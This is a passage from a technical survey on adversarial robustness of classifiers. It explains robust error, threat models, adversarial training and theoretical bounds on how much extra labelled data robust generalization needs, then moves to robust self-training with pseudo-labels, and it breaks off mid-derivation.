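# Does model scale pay down the extra data cost of robust generalization?

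## What do robust generalization, sample complexity and a prior mean?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the problem of altered inputs to 2004, when researchers showed that spammers could get past simple spam filters with a few edits that left the message readable, such as misspelling words that filters associate with spam or adding words that mostly appear in honest mail. A decade later, researchers found that deep neural networks that classify images have the same weakness to changes that a person cannot see. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

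Making a model robust takes extra computation and sometimes extra training data. Large models trained on vast general datasets can learn many ordinary tasks from few examples, so they might also be able to become robust from few examples. Testing this requires careful definitions, because a model can improve on ordinary inputs without becoming harder to fool.

### Standard error and robust error

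A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$, here an email, and returns a label $f(x)$, here "spam" or "legitimate". Emails and their true labels $y$ arrive according to a probability distribution $P$ that nobody observes directly. The standard error is the chance of a wrong label on a fresh email:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{std}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f(x)\neq y\right]$$

To define robust error, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, add a set $B(x)$ that contains every version of $x$ the adversary may send instead:

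$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\text{there is an } x'\in B(x) \text{ with } f(x')\neq y\right]$$

One harmful version is enough for the email to count as an error, even if the filter labels a thousand other versions correctly.

Suppose a filter counts the suspicious words in an email, subtracts the number of reassuring ones, and flags the email as spam if the result is above zero. In a test of ten emails, the five legitimate ones score below zero and the five spam emails score 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The filter misses the last spam email, so its standard error on this test is 10%. Now suppose an adversary can add up to two reassuring words to any email. The spam emails that scored 2 and 1 drop to 0 and −1, so the filter misses them too and the robust error is 30%. (Adding reassuring words to a legitimate email only lowers its score, so the filter still classifies it correctly.)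 If the adversary can add five words, the filter misses all the spam and the robust error is 50%, although the filter and its standard error haven't changed.

Standard generalization means a low standard error on new inputs from the training distribution, and robust generalization means a low robust error on them. The robust error is at least as large as the standard error if the allowed changes include leaving the input unchanged. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) points out that "robustness" has other uses in the literature. Some researchers mean stability when the data drift, and others mean the ability to detect a doctored input. Detection is a weaker ability, since a filter may detect tampering in an email and still give the email the wrong label.

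### The threat model and the perturbation radius

A robust error means little without its threat model, the stated set of changes that an adversary may make. Biggio and Roli describe attackers more broadly, by their goal, knowledge of the system and capability to manipulate data. In the formula above, $B(x)$ sets the attacker's capability, and the goal is to cause any wrong label. The attacker's knowledge is effectively unlimited, because a harmful change counts even if a real spammer would never find it.

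In practice, testers have to search for changes to the inputs that cause errors. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box when the attacker has little or none. White-box attacks are better for worst-case testing. But an attack can miss a change that would have worked, so the measured error is only a lower bound on the true robust error for those test inputs.

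The perturbation radius, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change that the threat model allows. In the spam example it counts added words. For images, researchers often let every pixel move by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$B(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

The subscript $\infty$ means that the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. Other distances count the changed pixels ($\ell_0$), add up the sizes of the changes ($\ell_1$), or measure straight-line distance ($\ell_2$). A model can withstand one kind of change and fail on another. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) therefore trains models against $\ell_\infty$ changes and then tests them on unaltered images, on $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and on common corruptions that no attacker has tuned to the model.

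All of this assumes that an allowed change doesn't alter the true label. That is usually true for small radii, but not always. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three people looked at attacked photographs within the permitted radius, and in some they saw a different object from the one on the label. Zero robust error is the wrong target when this happens.

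### From training error to sample complexity

Nobody can compute a probability over all future email, so training works with a sample. On $n$ labelled examples, the robust training error is the share for which at least one allowed change produces a wrong label:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\left[\text{there is an } x'\in B(x_i)\text{ with } f(x')\ne y_i\right]$$

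The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The robust test error is the same quantity measured on examples the model did not train on. The robust generalization gap is the robust test error minus the robust training error. For example, a filter could correctly classify every email in its training set under every permitted edit, yet misclassify many new emails when they are edited in the same ways. Its robust training error would be zero, and its robust generalization gap would be large.

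More training examples are the obvious remedy, and sample complexity is the number required. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) defines it as the smallest $n$ at which a learning method, with probability at least $1-\delta$, returns a classifier whose robust error is within $\tau$ of the best in a chosen class. (The paper writes $\tau$ as $\varepsilon$, which here denotes the radius.) The allowance $\delta$ covers the chance of drawing an unusually uninformative training set.

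Their definition requires the guarantee to hold for every possible data distribution, while Schmidt and colleagues study particular distributions. Robustness raises the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor under the first approach, but provably raises it by more in some cases under the second. Both results can hold because the distributions that are hardest for ordinary learning can hide a gap that appears on easier ones.

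The extra data cost is the number of examples that robust generalization needs beyond those that standard generalization needs at the same target error.

### Adversarial training

The usual way to lower the robust error is to train on attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as a minimum over the model's weights $\theta$ of a maximum over allowed changes $\delta$ (no longer the failure probability):

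$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example. The inner maximization is an attack on the current model. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that even the attacked inputs have a low loss.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. The method starts at a random point within the radius of the original image. In each round, it computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any pixel that has left the radius back inside it. After several rounds, training updates the weights using the resulting image and its original label. On CIFAR-10,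 a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they used 7 rounds and a radius of 8 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, they used 40 rounds.

Those rounds make the method slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* measures computation in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. An ordinary training step takes about 3, because it includes one forward pass and a backward pass that computes the gradients and takes as much computation as about two forward passes. An attack round takes about 2, because its backward pass needs gradients for the image but not for the weights. Ten rounds and one pass on the unaltered image make 21. The training loss in this case, TRADES, compares the model's outputs on the altered and unaltered image, so the final update processes both versions and takes another 6. The total is 27, nine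 times an ordinary step.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives a coarser rule, that a training step with $T$ attack rounds takes $T+1$ times as much compute. *Fast is better than free* (2020) puts the slowdown at about the number of rounds. The method in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reduces this compute by taking the image gradient from the same backward pass that updates the weights. It repeats each batch several times but makes fewer passes over the dataset. Adversarial training doesn't change the compute needed to run the finished model. It also doesn't add labelled examples, since an attacked copy of an email is still the same email with the same label. Whether adversarial training needs more labelled data depends on the size of the gap.

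### Worst-case changes and natural shift

Inputs also change when nobody is attacking. For example, a company launches a product, its customers write about it in words that were not in the spam filter's training data, and the filter starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. This is distribution shift, a difference between training and deployment data that no adversary chose. The test emails now come from a new distribution $Q$, and the error of interest is $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}[f(x)\ne y]$.

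The shifted error is an average over inputs drawn from $Q$, while the robust error uses the worst member of $B(x)$ for each input $x$. Neither error bounds the other, because an email about the new product may be far outside the permitted edits of any old email, and the edit that best fools the filter may never occur by chance.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use "natural" only for shifts made up of unmodified images, such as a freshly collected version of an old test set. They class both adversarial examples and simulated fog as synthetic, although fog is not aimed at any model's weak spot. Across 204 image models, they found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may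 also need a threat model that natural shift does not imply. Evidence that large models cope well with new kinds of photographs therefore does not show how well they cope with an attacker.

### A pretrained model as a prior

Pretraining means training a model on a large, general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained weights on examples of that task. For in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples, called demonstrations, into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights.

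In statistics, a prior is what a learner favours before it sees the data. A strong and accurate prior leaves less to learn from the data. Researchers sometimes build a prior explicitly from a pretrained model. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022) turns pretrained weights into a probability distribution over weights, which then guides learning on the new task. It compares this prior with a bell curve centred on zero, which contains no knowledge from earlier training.

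Ordinary fine-tuning has no such explicit distribution, but the starting point can have a similar effect. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) show how in a simple network in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*. When many settings fit the task examples perfectly, gradient training that converges ends at the one closest to the pretrained model, under a particular measure of distance. In the limit they study, using a feature that the pretrained model already used with the same sign adds no distance, while bringing in a new feature does. In spam detection, for example, a model that already associates certain words with fraud would need task examples mainly to find the words it lacks. But if the pretrained model relied on an irrelevant feature, fine-tuning may keep it.

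For in-context learning the prior is over tasks. Let $D$ be the demonstrations and $t$ a possible task. An ideal Bayesian learner would predict with

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_t p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid D),\qquad p(t\mid D)\propto p(D\mid t)\,p(t)$$

where $p(t)$ says how plausible each task was before the prompt, which here depends on the pretraining data. In the experiments of *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, generally came closer to this ideal predictor with more pretraining and longer prompts.

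A prior that suits ordinary inputs may not suit inputs that an attacker has altered. For example, pretraining could teach a model that reassuring words signal legitimate email. This is true on average, but a spammer can exploit it by adding reassuring words to spam.

### Scale, costs and the question

"Scale" can refer to a model's parameter count, the amount of data used to pretrain it, or the compute used to train it. These often rise together, since a bigger model usually gets more data and always needs more computation per example. But they can vary separately, and a study that varies only the parameter count shows little about the effect of more pretraining data.

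Task examples, pretraining data and compute also need to be counted separately. Task examples are the labelled emails, images or demonstrations for a particular task, and people often have to produce them. Pretraining data are general, usually need no labels for the task, and can be shared by many later tasks. Compute is the arithmetic done in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

A model that needs fewer task examples may still use more compute. Fine-tuning compute grows roughly with the parameter count times the number of examples processed. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters needs 10,000 task examples and one with 10 billion needs 2,000. With the same number of passes over the data and the same attack, the larger model uses a fifth of the examples but twice the fine-tuning compute, not counting pretraining.

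For a fixed threat model, radius and target error, let $n_{\mathrm{std}}(s)$ be the number of task examples a pretrained model of scale $s$ needs to bring its standard error down to the target, and let $n_{\mathrm{rob}}(s)$ be the number it needs to bring its robust error down to the same level. The question is whether $n_{\mathrm{rob}}(s)$ falls as $s$ grows, and whether it falls by a larger factor than $n_{\mathrm{std}}(s)$.

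An experiment might train a small and a large model on the same 10,000 examples and find that the large one has lower robust error. This shows that the large model did better with the same data, but not how many examples it saved. Estimating that number requires a learning curve for each model, with robust error measured at several training-set sizes.

The second half of the question matters because larger models may need less data for everything, not just for robustness. Suppose a small model needs 1,000 examples for the standard target and 10,000 for the robust one, while a larger model needs 500 and 5,000. The extra data needed for robustness halves, from 9,000 examples to 4,500, but the robust target still takes ten times as many examples as the standard one. If the larger model instead needed 500 and 2,000, the ratio would fall to four, and scale would have helped with robustness in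 particular. If it needed 500 and 10,000, the ratio would double to twenty, because scale would have helped only with the standard target.

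## How much more data does robustness need in theory?

How much extra data robustness needs depends on how the data are distributed. For some distributions it needs no extra examples, and for others no number of examples is enough. Much of the theory starts from an artificial dataset that Schmidt and colleagues analysed. One training example from this dataset is enough to classify ordinary inputs well, but the number needed for robust classification grows with the number of pixels.

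### One example against many

Take images with $d$ pixels in two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The average image of the positive class is $\mu$, and that of the negative class is $-\mu$. Each example starts as the average image of its class and then receives independent bell-curve (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

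The length of $\mu$ is $\sqrt d$, so a typical pixel has an average of about 1 or −1. Schmidt and colleagues allow noise as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. In a large image, this noise can be much larger than the signal in a single pixel, but the classes remain easy to tell apart because weak evidence adds up over many pixels.

The learner multiplies each training image by its label, averages the results into a vector of weights $w$, and labels a new image $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$. With high probability, training on a single example gives this classifier a standard error of at most 1%.

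For robust error, the adversary may move every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the same averaging method reaches a robust error of 1% if

$$n\ \ge\ C\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is at most ¼. (For a very small radius, below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example is still enough.) Their third theorem says that no learner can do much better. If $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, the expected robust error of any method is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, which is almost as bad as guessing.

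The proof of this lower bound draws the average image $\mu$ at random, with each pixel from a standard bell curve, and averages the error over the draws. After $n$ examples with label-weighted average $\bar x$, the best estimate of $\mu$ is

$$m=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,\bar x$$

Given the training data, a new positive image follows a distribution centred on $m$, and a new negative image follows a distribution of the same shape centred on $-m$. If no pixel of $m$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, the adversary can subtract $m$ from every positive image and add it to every negative one. Both distributions are then identical and centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. More examples make $m$ larger, until some of its pixels exceed $\varepsilon$ and the adversary can no longer use this attack.

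The bound holds for any kind of model and any amount of computation, so a larger network trained from scratch can't avoid it in this setting. But because $\mu$ is drawn at random, the learner starts with no idea which average image is likely. Schmidt and colleagues note that a learner with prior information about the right $\mu$ could need fewer examples. Pretraining might provide such information.

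The attack in the proof adds the same pattern to every image in a class, so the bound also applies to a worst-case distribution shift that moves each class's average image by up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel.

### Where the square root comes from

The growth with $\sqrt d$ follows from the angle between the learned weights and the true average image. The average of $n$ label-weighted examples is $\mu$ plus leftover noise, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$ on each pixel. The squared length of $\mu$ is $d$ and the squared length of the leftover noise is about $d\sigma^2/n$. In high dimensions the two are almost perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between the learned and true directions is about

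$$\cos\alpha\approx\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{d+d\sigma^2/n}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}$$

With the weights scaled to length 1, the score $y\,(w\cdot x)$ has average $\sqrt d\cos\alpha$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier is right when this score is positive, so keeping standard error at or below 1% requires the average to be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero.

The adversary can lower the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. When the pixels of $\mu$ come from a bell curve, as in the lower bound, this sum is about $0.8\sqrt d$. For 1% robust error the classifier therefore needs

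$$\cos\alpha\ \ge\ 0.8\,\varepsilon+\frac{2.33\,\sigma}{\sqrt d}$$

For example, an image might have $d=1{,}000{,}000$ pixels and noise of $\sigma=15$ (these values are invented, and the arithmetic is not from the paper).

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Cosine needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard error) | 0.035 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.235 | about 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.435 | about 53 |

With one training example, the cosine is 0.067 and the average score is 67. The standard deviation is 15, so fewer than one ordinary image in 100,000 is misclassified. But an attack of radius 0.25 can lower every score by about 200, so almost every attacked image is misclassified. With fourteen examples, the average score rises to about 242, which leaves 42 after the attack, or 2.8 standard deviations above zero.

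The adversary does so much damage because its small changes to a million pixels all push in the same direction and add up, whereas random noise would mostly cancel out.

When $n$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, the cosine is roughly $\sqrt n/\sigma$, and the condition becomes

$$n\approx\sigma^2\left(0.8\,\varepsilon+\frac{2.33\,\sigma}{\sqrt d}\right)^2$$

Setting $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ gives $n\approx 5.4\,c^4$ for standard error, so the number of examples does not depend on the number of pixels. For robust error in large images, the same setting gives $n\approx 0.64\,c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Doubling the radius $\varepsilon$ therefore requires about four times as many examples, as the table shows, and quadrupling the number of pixels requires about twice as many.

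The theorems describe this growth well, but their constants are too loose to predict actual counts. The proof of the upper bound requires $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$, so $\sigma$ can be at most about 1 for a million pixels. With its constants filled in, the lower bound is less than one example at both radii in the table. The counts of 14 and 53 come from the cosine formula.

### When a threshold removes the extra cost

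A different dataset can be just as easy for ordinary learning but much easier for robust learning. In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every pixel is either −1 or +1. The two classes have exactly opposite pixel patterns, and each pixel of an example matches its class pattern with probability $\tfrac12+b$.

One example is again enough for low standard error if $b$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. With a million pixels, each pixel has to match the pattern only about 54% of the time for one example to give a standard error of 1%.

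A linear classifier, which labels an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, again needs many more examples to become robust. The lower bound is of order $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$. Linear classifiers can withstand only small changes here, because above a radius of $3b$ every one of them has a robust error of at least one in six, no matter how much data it trains on. At the radii where they can be robust, which are of order $b$, the bound is about $\sqrt d$ examples, the same as in the first model up to the logarithm.

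A small nonlinear step removes the need for extra data. Before classifying an image, the program replaces every pixel that is zero or higher with +1 and every negative pixel with −1. A change smaller than 1 can't flip a pixel's sign, so this step restores the original image exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has at most 1% robust error for every radius below 1.

The step needs no training data because whoever adds it already knows that the pixels are binary. It would not help in the Gaussian model, where the lower bound also covers nonlinear methods.

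### The 2018 experiments on images

Schmidt and colleagues also looked for the gap in real image data. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the whole training set, even under attack. On new images, it had 87% standard accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy. The 47% was the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time.

The network had enough capacity to be robust on its training images, so the problem was that this robustness didn't generalize to new ones. But the result doesn't show how many more training images would have closed the gap, or whether any number would have. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, by contrast, robust accuracy reached about 90% and differed little between training and test images.

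They then trained networks on random subsets of increasing size, each containing the smaller ones, from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographed house-number digits. They attacked every trained network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. For each subset size and test radius, they kept the best result across several training radii and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more examples than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Measuring how much extra data robustness needs requires learning curves like these, but these cover only networks trained from scratch.

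MNIST images are nearly black and white, so the binary model predicts that thresholding should help. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with two fixed filters, one with a low cutoff and one with a high cutoff, each passing on only the part of a pixel's brightness above its cutoff. Robust training then needed far fewer examples. The original network could have learned the same filters, so the change added no capacity. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs are far from binary.

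### How the gap depends on the distribution

The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues covers a narrow case, with little noise and a radius of at most ¼. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) removes most of these restrictions. It allows correlated noise and many kinds of input changes, including those measured by any $\ell_p$ distance with $p\ge1$.

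Their central quantity is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far apart the two classes are after the adversary has moved them as close together as it can. If the noise on each pixel is independent with standard deviation 1, the ratio is

$$r_{\mathrm{adv}}=2\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\|\mu-z\|_2$$

where the size of $z$ uses the distance in the threat model. Without an adversary, $z$ is zero and the ratio is simply the distance between the two class averages.

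Two datasets can have the same ordinary signal-to-noise ratio but very different adversarial ones. In an example by Dan and colleagues, both average images have length 6, but one spreads its signal evenly over all $d$ pixels and the other puts it all in one pixel. The adversary can change each pixel by up to $6/\sqrt d$. That is enough to cancel the evenly spread signal, so no classifier does better than guessing on the first dataset. On the second, when $d$ is large, the same change barely affects the one strong pixel, and the best robust error is far below one in a million.

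The ratio also sets the number of examples. Dan and colleagues show that the excess robust error, meaning the amount above the best possible robust error, is of order

$$e^{-r_{\mathrm{adv}}^2/8}\,\frac dn$$

up to smaller factors. They prove both that a method achieves this and that no method can do better for every dataset with the same ratio. The formula for standard error is the same, with the ordinary ratio in place of the adversarial one.

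If the adversary can move an input by a straight-line distance of $\varepsilon$, dividing the two formulas shows that robust learning needs about $\exp(\varepsilon\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon^2/2)$ times as many examples for the same excess error. When the average image has length $\|\mu\|_2=4$, the factor is about 2.6 at a radius of 0.25, 33 at a radius of 1, and 400 at a radius of 2. Depending on the radius and the signal strength, the factor ranges from constant to exponential in $d$.

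This comparison uses excess error, but the extra data that robustness requires is measured at the same total error. In the example with length 4 and radius 2, the lowest possible robust error is 2.3%, while the lowest possible standard error is about 0.003%. No amount of data can therefore bring robust error down to 1%, although that target is easy to reach for standard error.

The best robust classifier can also differ from the best standard one. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that when one Gaussian class is more common than the other, no classifier minimizes both standard and robust error. Dan and colleagues point out that simple averaging approaches the best standard classifier as the data grow, so its robust error can level off above the lowest possible value.

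Their own method first estimates the average image and then subtracts the adversary's most damaging change. For independent noise and changes of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel, this means ignoring every pixel whose average is smaller than $\varepsilon$ and shrinking the other averages. In the million-pixel example, once the radius exceeds about 1.2, averaging can't reach 1% robust error at any sample size, but a classifier that ignores the weak pixels could.

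### Well-separated classes

In the Gaussian models the classes overlap, so part of the gap comes from the difference between the best possible standard and robust errors. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, removed this difference by studying data for which some linear classifier has zero robust error. They argued that many real tasks have well-separated classes.

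Even then, robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning. A standard method for ordinary learning chooses the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest example. If the spread of the data is at most a fixed multiple of the margin, this method needs on the order of $1/\tau$ examples to reach an error of $\tau$, regardless of the number of features $d$. For robust learning, they proved that every method needs on the order of $d/\tau$ examples on some distribution of this kind. The result holds for every $\ell_p$ distance with $p>1$, including $\ell_\infty$.

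In the hard distributions, the gap between the classes is just wide enough to keep altered inputs from different classes apart. Many boundaries separate the unaltered inputs, but only one also separates all the altered ones. To find it, the learner needs examples from the very edge of each class, and the number of these it needs grows with the dimension.

If there is room to spare, the dependence on dimension disappears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attack each training example in turn and update the classifier whenever the attacked version gets the wrong label. Suppose that some margin $\gamma$ remains between the boundary and the classes after the adversary has made every allowed change, and let $\Delta$ be the width of the data including those changes. The expected robust error of this method is then at most of order

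$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\gamma^2 n}$$

If the width is 20 times the spare margin, this is of order $400/n$, whether the images have a hundred pixels or a million. Robustness still requires more data, because the adversary uses up part of the margin, but the extra amount no longer grows with the size of the input.

It is therefore hard to say which of these results applies to real photographs or text. In their survey, Xiong and colleagues found that most formal work on data and robustness uses simple artificial distributions with unrealistic assumptions. They also found no standard way to measure how well the classes in a real dataset are separated.

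### Guarantees for every distribution

Another line of theory limits the set of classifiers and assumes nothing about the distribution. It measures the richness of this set by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on $d$ features, the VC dimension is $d+1$. Ordinary learning is possible for every distribution exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and it is then enough to pick a classifier from the set that best fits the training data.

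A learner that must choose its classifier from a fixed set, called a proper learner, may fail to learn robustly however much data it has. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a set with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. For any proper learner and any number of examples, there is a distribution on which some classifier in the set has zero robust error, but the one the learner chooses has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

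The construction uses classifiers that all label the original inputs correctly, but each one mislabels altered versions of some inputs. The learner can detect these errors only near its training examples, so it may pick a classifier that fails on altered versions of inputs it has not seen.

An improper learner may return something outside the set, such as a majority vote. In the basic version of the construction, no two classifiers share a flaw, so a majority vote among any three of them is always right. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learning works for every set with a finite VC dimension. But their bound on the number of examples needed could be exponential in that dimension, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still describes the known bounds as exponential.

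Hanneke and Shaeiri closed this gap in September 2026. For a set with VC dimension $v$, they proved that the number of examples needed is at most of order

$$\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\tau}$$

when some classifier in the set has zero robust error, where $\tau$ is the target error and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. Without that assumption, $\tau^2$ replaces $\tau$ and the target becomes excess error. Both rates match ordinary learning for every possible threat model. For a VC dimension of 20, the part that depends on the dimension falls from something like $2^{20}$, about a million, to 20, ignoring constants.

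These guarantees are very conservative. For linear classifiers on a million pixels and an error of 1%, even the more favourable rate requires on the order of 100 million examples, for both standard and robust learning. In the Gaussian example, standard learning needed only 1 and robust learning 14, so the bound easily allows a gap of that size. The guarantee also does not cover ordinary adversarial training, which returns a single network from the set it searches, because Montasser and colleagues showed that such methods can fail.

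A weaker definition of robustness can also remove the gap. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers classifiers that must be right for all but a small share of the allowed changes to an input. For some sets of classifiers, learning to meet this weaker requirement takes the same number of examples as ordinary learning, however small the share, while full robustness can be impossible to learn. The weaker guarantee is useful against random changes but less so against an attacker, who would search for the exceptions.

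### When more data widens the gap

Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that more training data can make this problem worse. They trained a standard and a robust model on the same examples and compared their losses on unaltered test inputs.

Their main example again has two Gaussian classes and an adversary that can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. The loss, $-y\,(w\cdot x)$, has no lower bound, so they cap the size of each weight. The standard model gives every feature the maximum weight, with a sign that matches the feature's estimated average. The robust model does this only for features whose estimated average is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. It gives the others zero weight, because the adversary could reverse their effect.

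With few examples, estimates of feature strength are noisy, and a weak feature often appears stronger than $\varepsilon$. Both models then use it and perform about equally well on ordinary inputs. With more examples, the estimate gets closer to the feature's true strength. If the true strength is below $\varepsilon$, the robust model stops using the feature and does worse than the standard model on ordinary inputs.

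If every feature is weaker than $\varepsilon$, the gap grows with each new example. If every feature is stronger than $\varepsilon$, the gap grows at first and later shrinks towards zero. The growth can last for many examples when the features are only slightly stronger than $\varepsilon$. If the noise's standard deviation is twice the feature's strength, the gap in Chen and colleagues' formula grows up to at least 18 examples when $\varepsilon$ is 90% of that strength, and up to at least 36 when it is 99%.

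*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) uses the same setting to study the robust model's own loss on unaltered inputs. For a small radius, every new example lowers the loss. For a radius just below the strength of the features, the loss falls, rises and then falls again as examples are added, and the rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as the radius approaches that strength. If the radius is at least as large as the strongest feature, after some point every new example raises the loss.

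The linear loss is unusual, so Min and colleagues also built a toy problem in which they count actual errors. The inputs lie in columns, with a positive point just above the middle of each column and a negative point just below it. In a column without training examples, the learner puts the boundary in the middle, which classifies both points correctly. In a column with a training example, the robust learner moves the boundary away from that example and, if the radius is large, past the point of the other class, so each new column in the training data can add an error. Min and colleagues say this problem is too simple to model real data, but they saw similar effects in simulations with support vector machines and linear regression.

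These results all measure performance on unaltered inputs, and they don't show that robust error rises with more data. In the Gaussian setting, when the radius is larger than every feature's strength, the adversary can cancel the whole signal, so the best possible robust error is 50%. With more data, the robust model only learns not to rely on any feature, and neither more examples nor a larger model can bring its robust error below 50%.

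## Can unlabelled or generated data replace labelled examples?

The sample sizes in the theorems are numbers of labelled inputs. Inputs are often easier to collect than to label. A company can store millions of emails automatically, but a person has to read each one to say whether it is spam. Unlabelled inputs can replace most of the labelled ones that robustness seems to need, but the total number of inputs stays high and training takes more compute.

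Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, explain why labels matter less here. A classifier $f$ fails on an attacked input either because it was already wrong on the unaltered input or because the attack changed its answer:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{std}}(f)+\Pr\left[\text{there is an } x'\in B(x)\text{ with } f(x')\ne f(x)\right]$$

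The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust error of 54%. Standard error, meaning mistakes on unaltered images, accounted for 13 points, and answers that changed under attack accounted for the other 41. Only the standard error depends on the true label, so training can reduce the changes under attack without labels.

### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turn this into a method with three steps:

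1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, without any attacks.
2. Let this classifier label a large set of unlabelled inputs. Its guesses are known as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on both sets.

With $n$ labelled examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and $m$ unlabelled inputs $\tilde x_j$ with pseudo-labels $\tilde y_j$, the last step minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)+w\sum_{j=1}^{m}L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta,\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$$

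where $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is a loss on attacked inputs and $w$ sets how much the pseudo-labelled data count. The first classifier can be easy to fool, because it only ever labels unaltered inputs. It therefore needs only as many labels as standard generalization does.

In the earlier two-Gaussian example with a million pixels, one labelled image gave an almost perfect standard classifier, while robustness at a radius of 0.25 took about 14. If the one-image classifier labels the other 13, its pseudo-labels are almost certainly all correct, and averaging the 14 images gives the same result as before. This still takes 14 images, but only one needs a label. Uesato and colleagues prove for this model in general that one labelled image and on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled images are enough for 1% robust error.

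The total number of examples, labelled and unlabelled, can't fall much further, because the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for learners that see every label, and removing labels can't make the task easier.

Carmon and colleagues study a harder version of the model, in which the first classifier may be wrong on up to a third of ordinary images. If a share $p$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the wrongly labelled images cancel some of the correctly labelled ones, and the average becomes roughly

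$$(1-2p)\,\mu+\text{noise}$$

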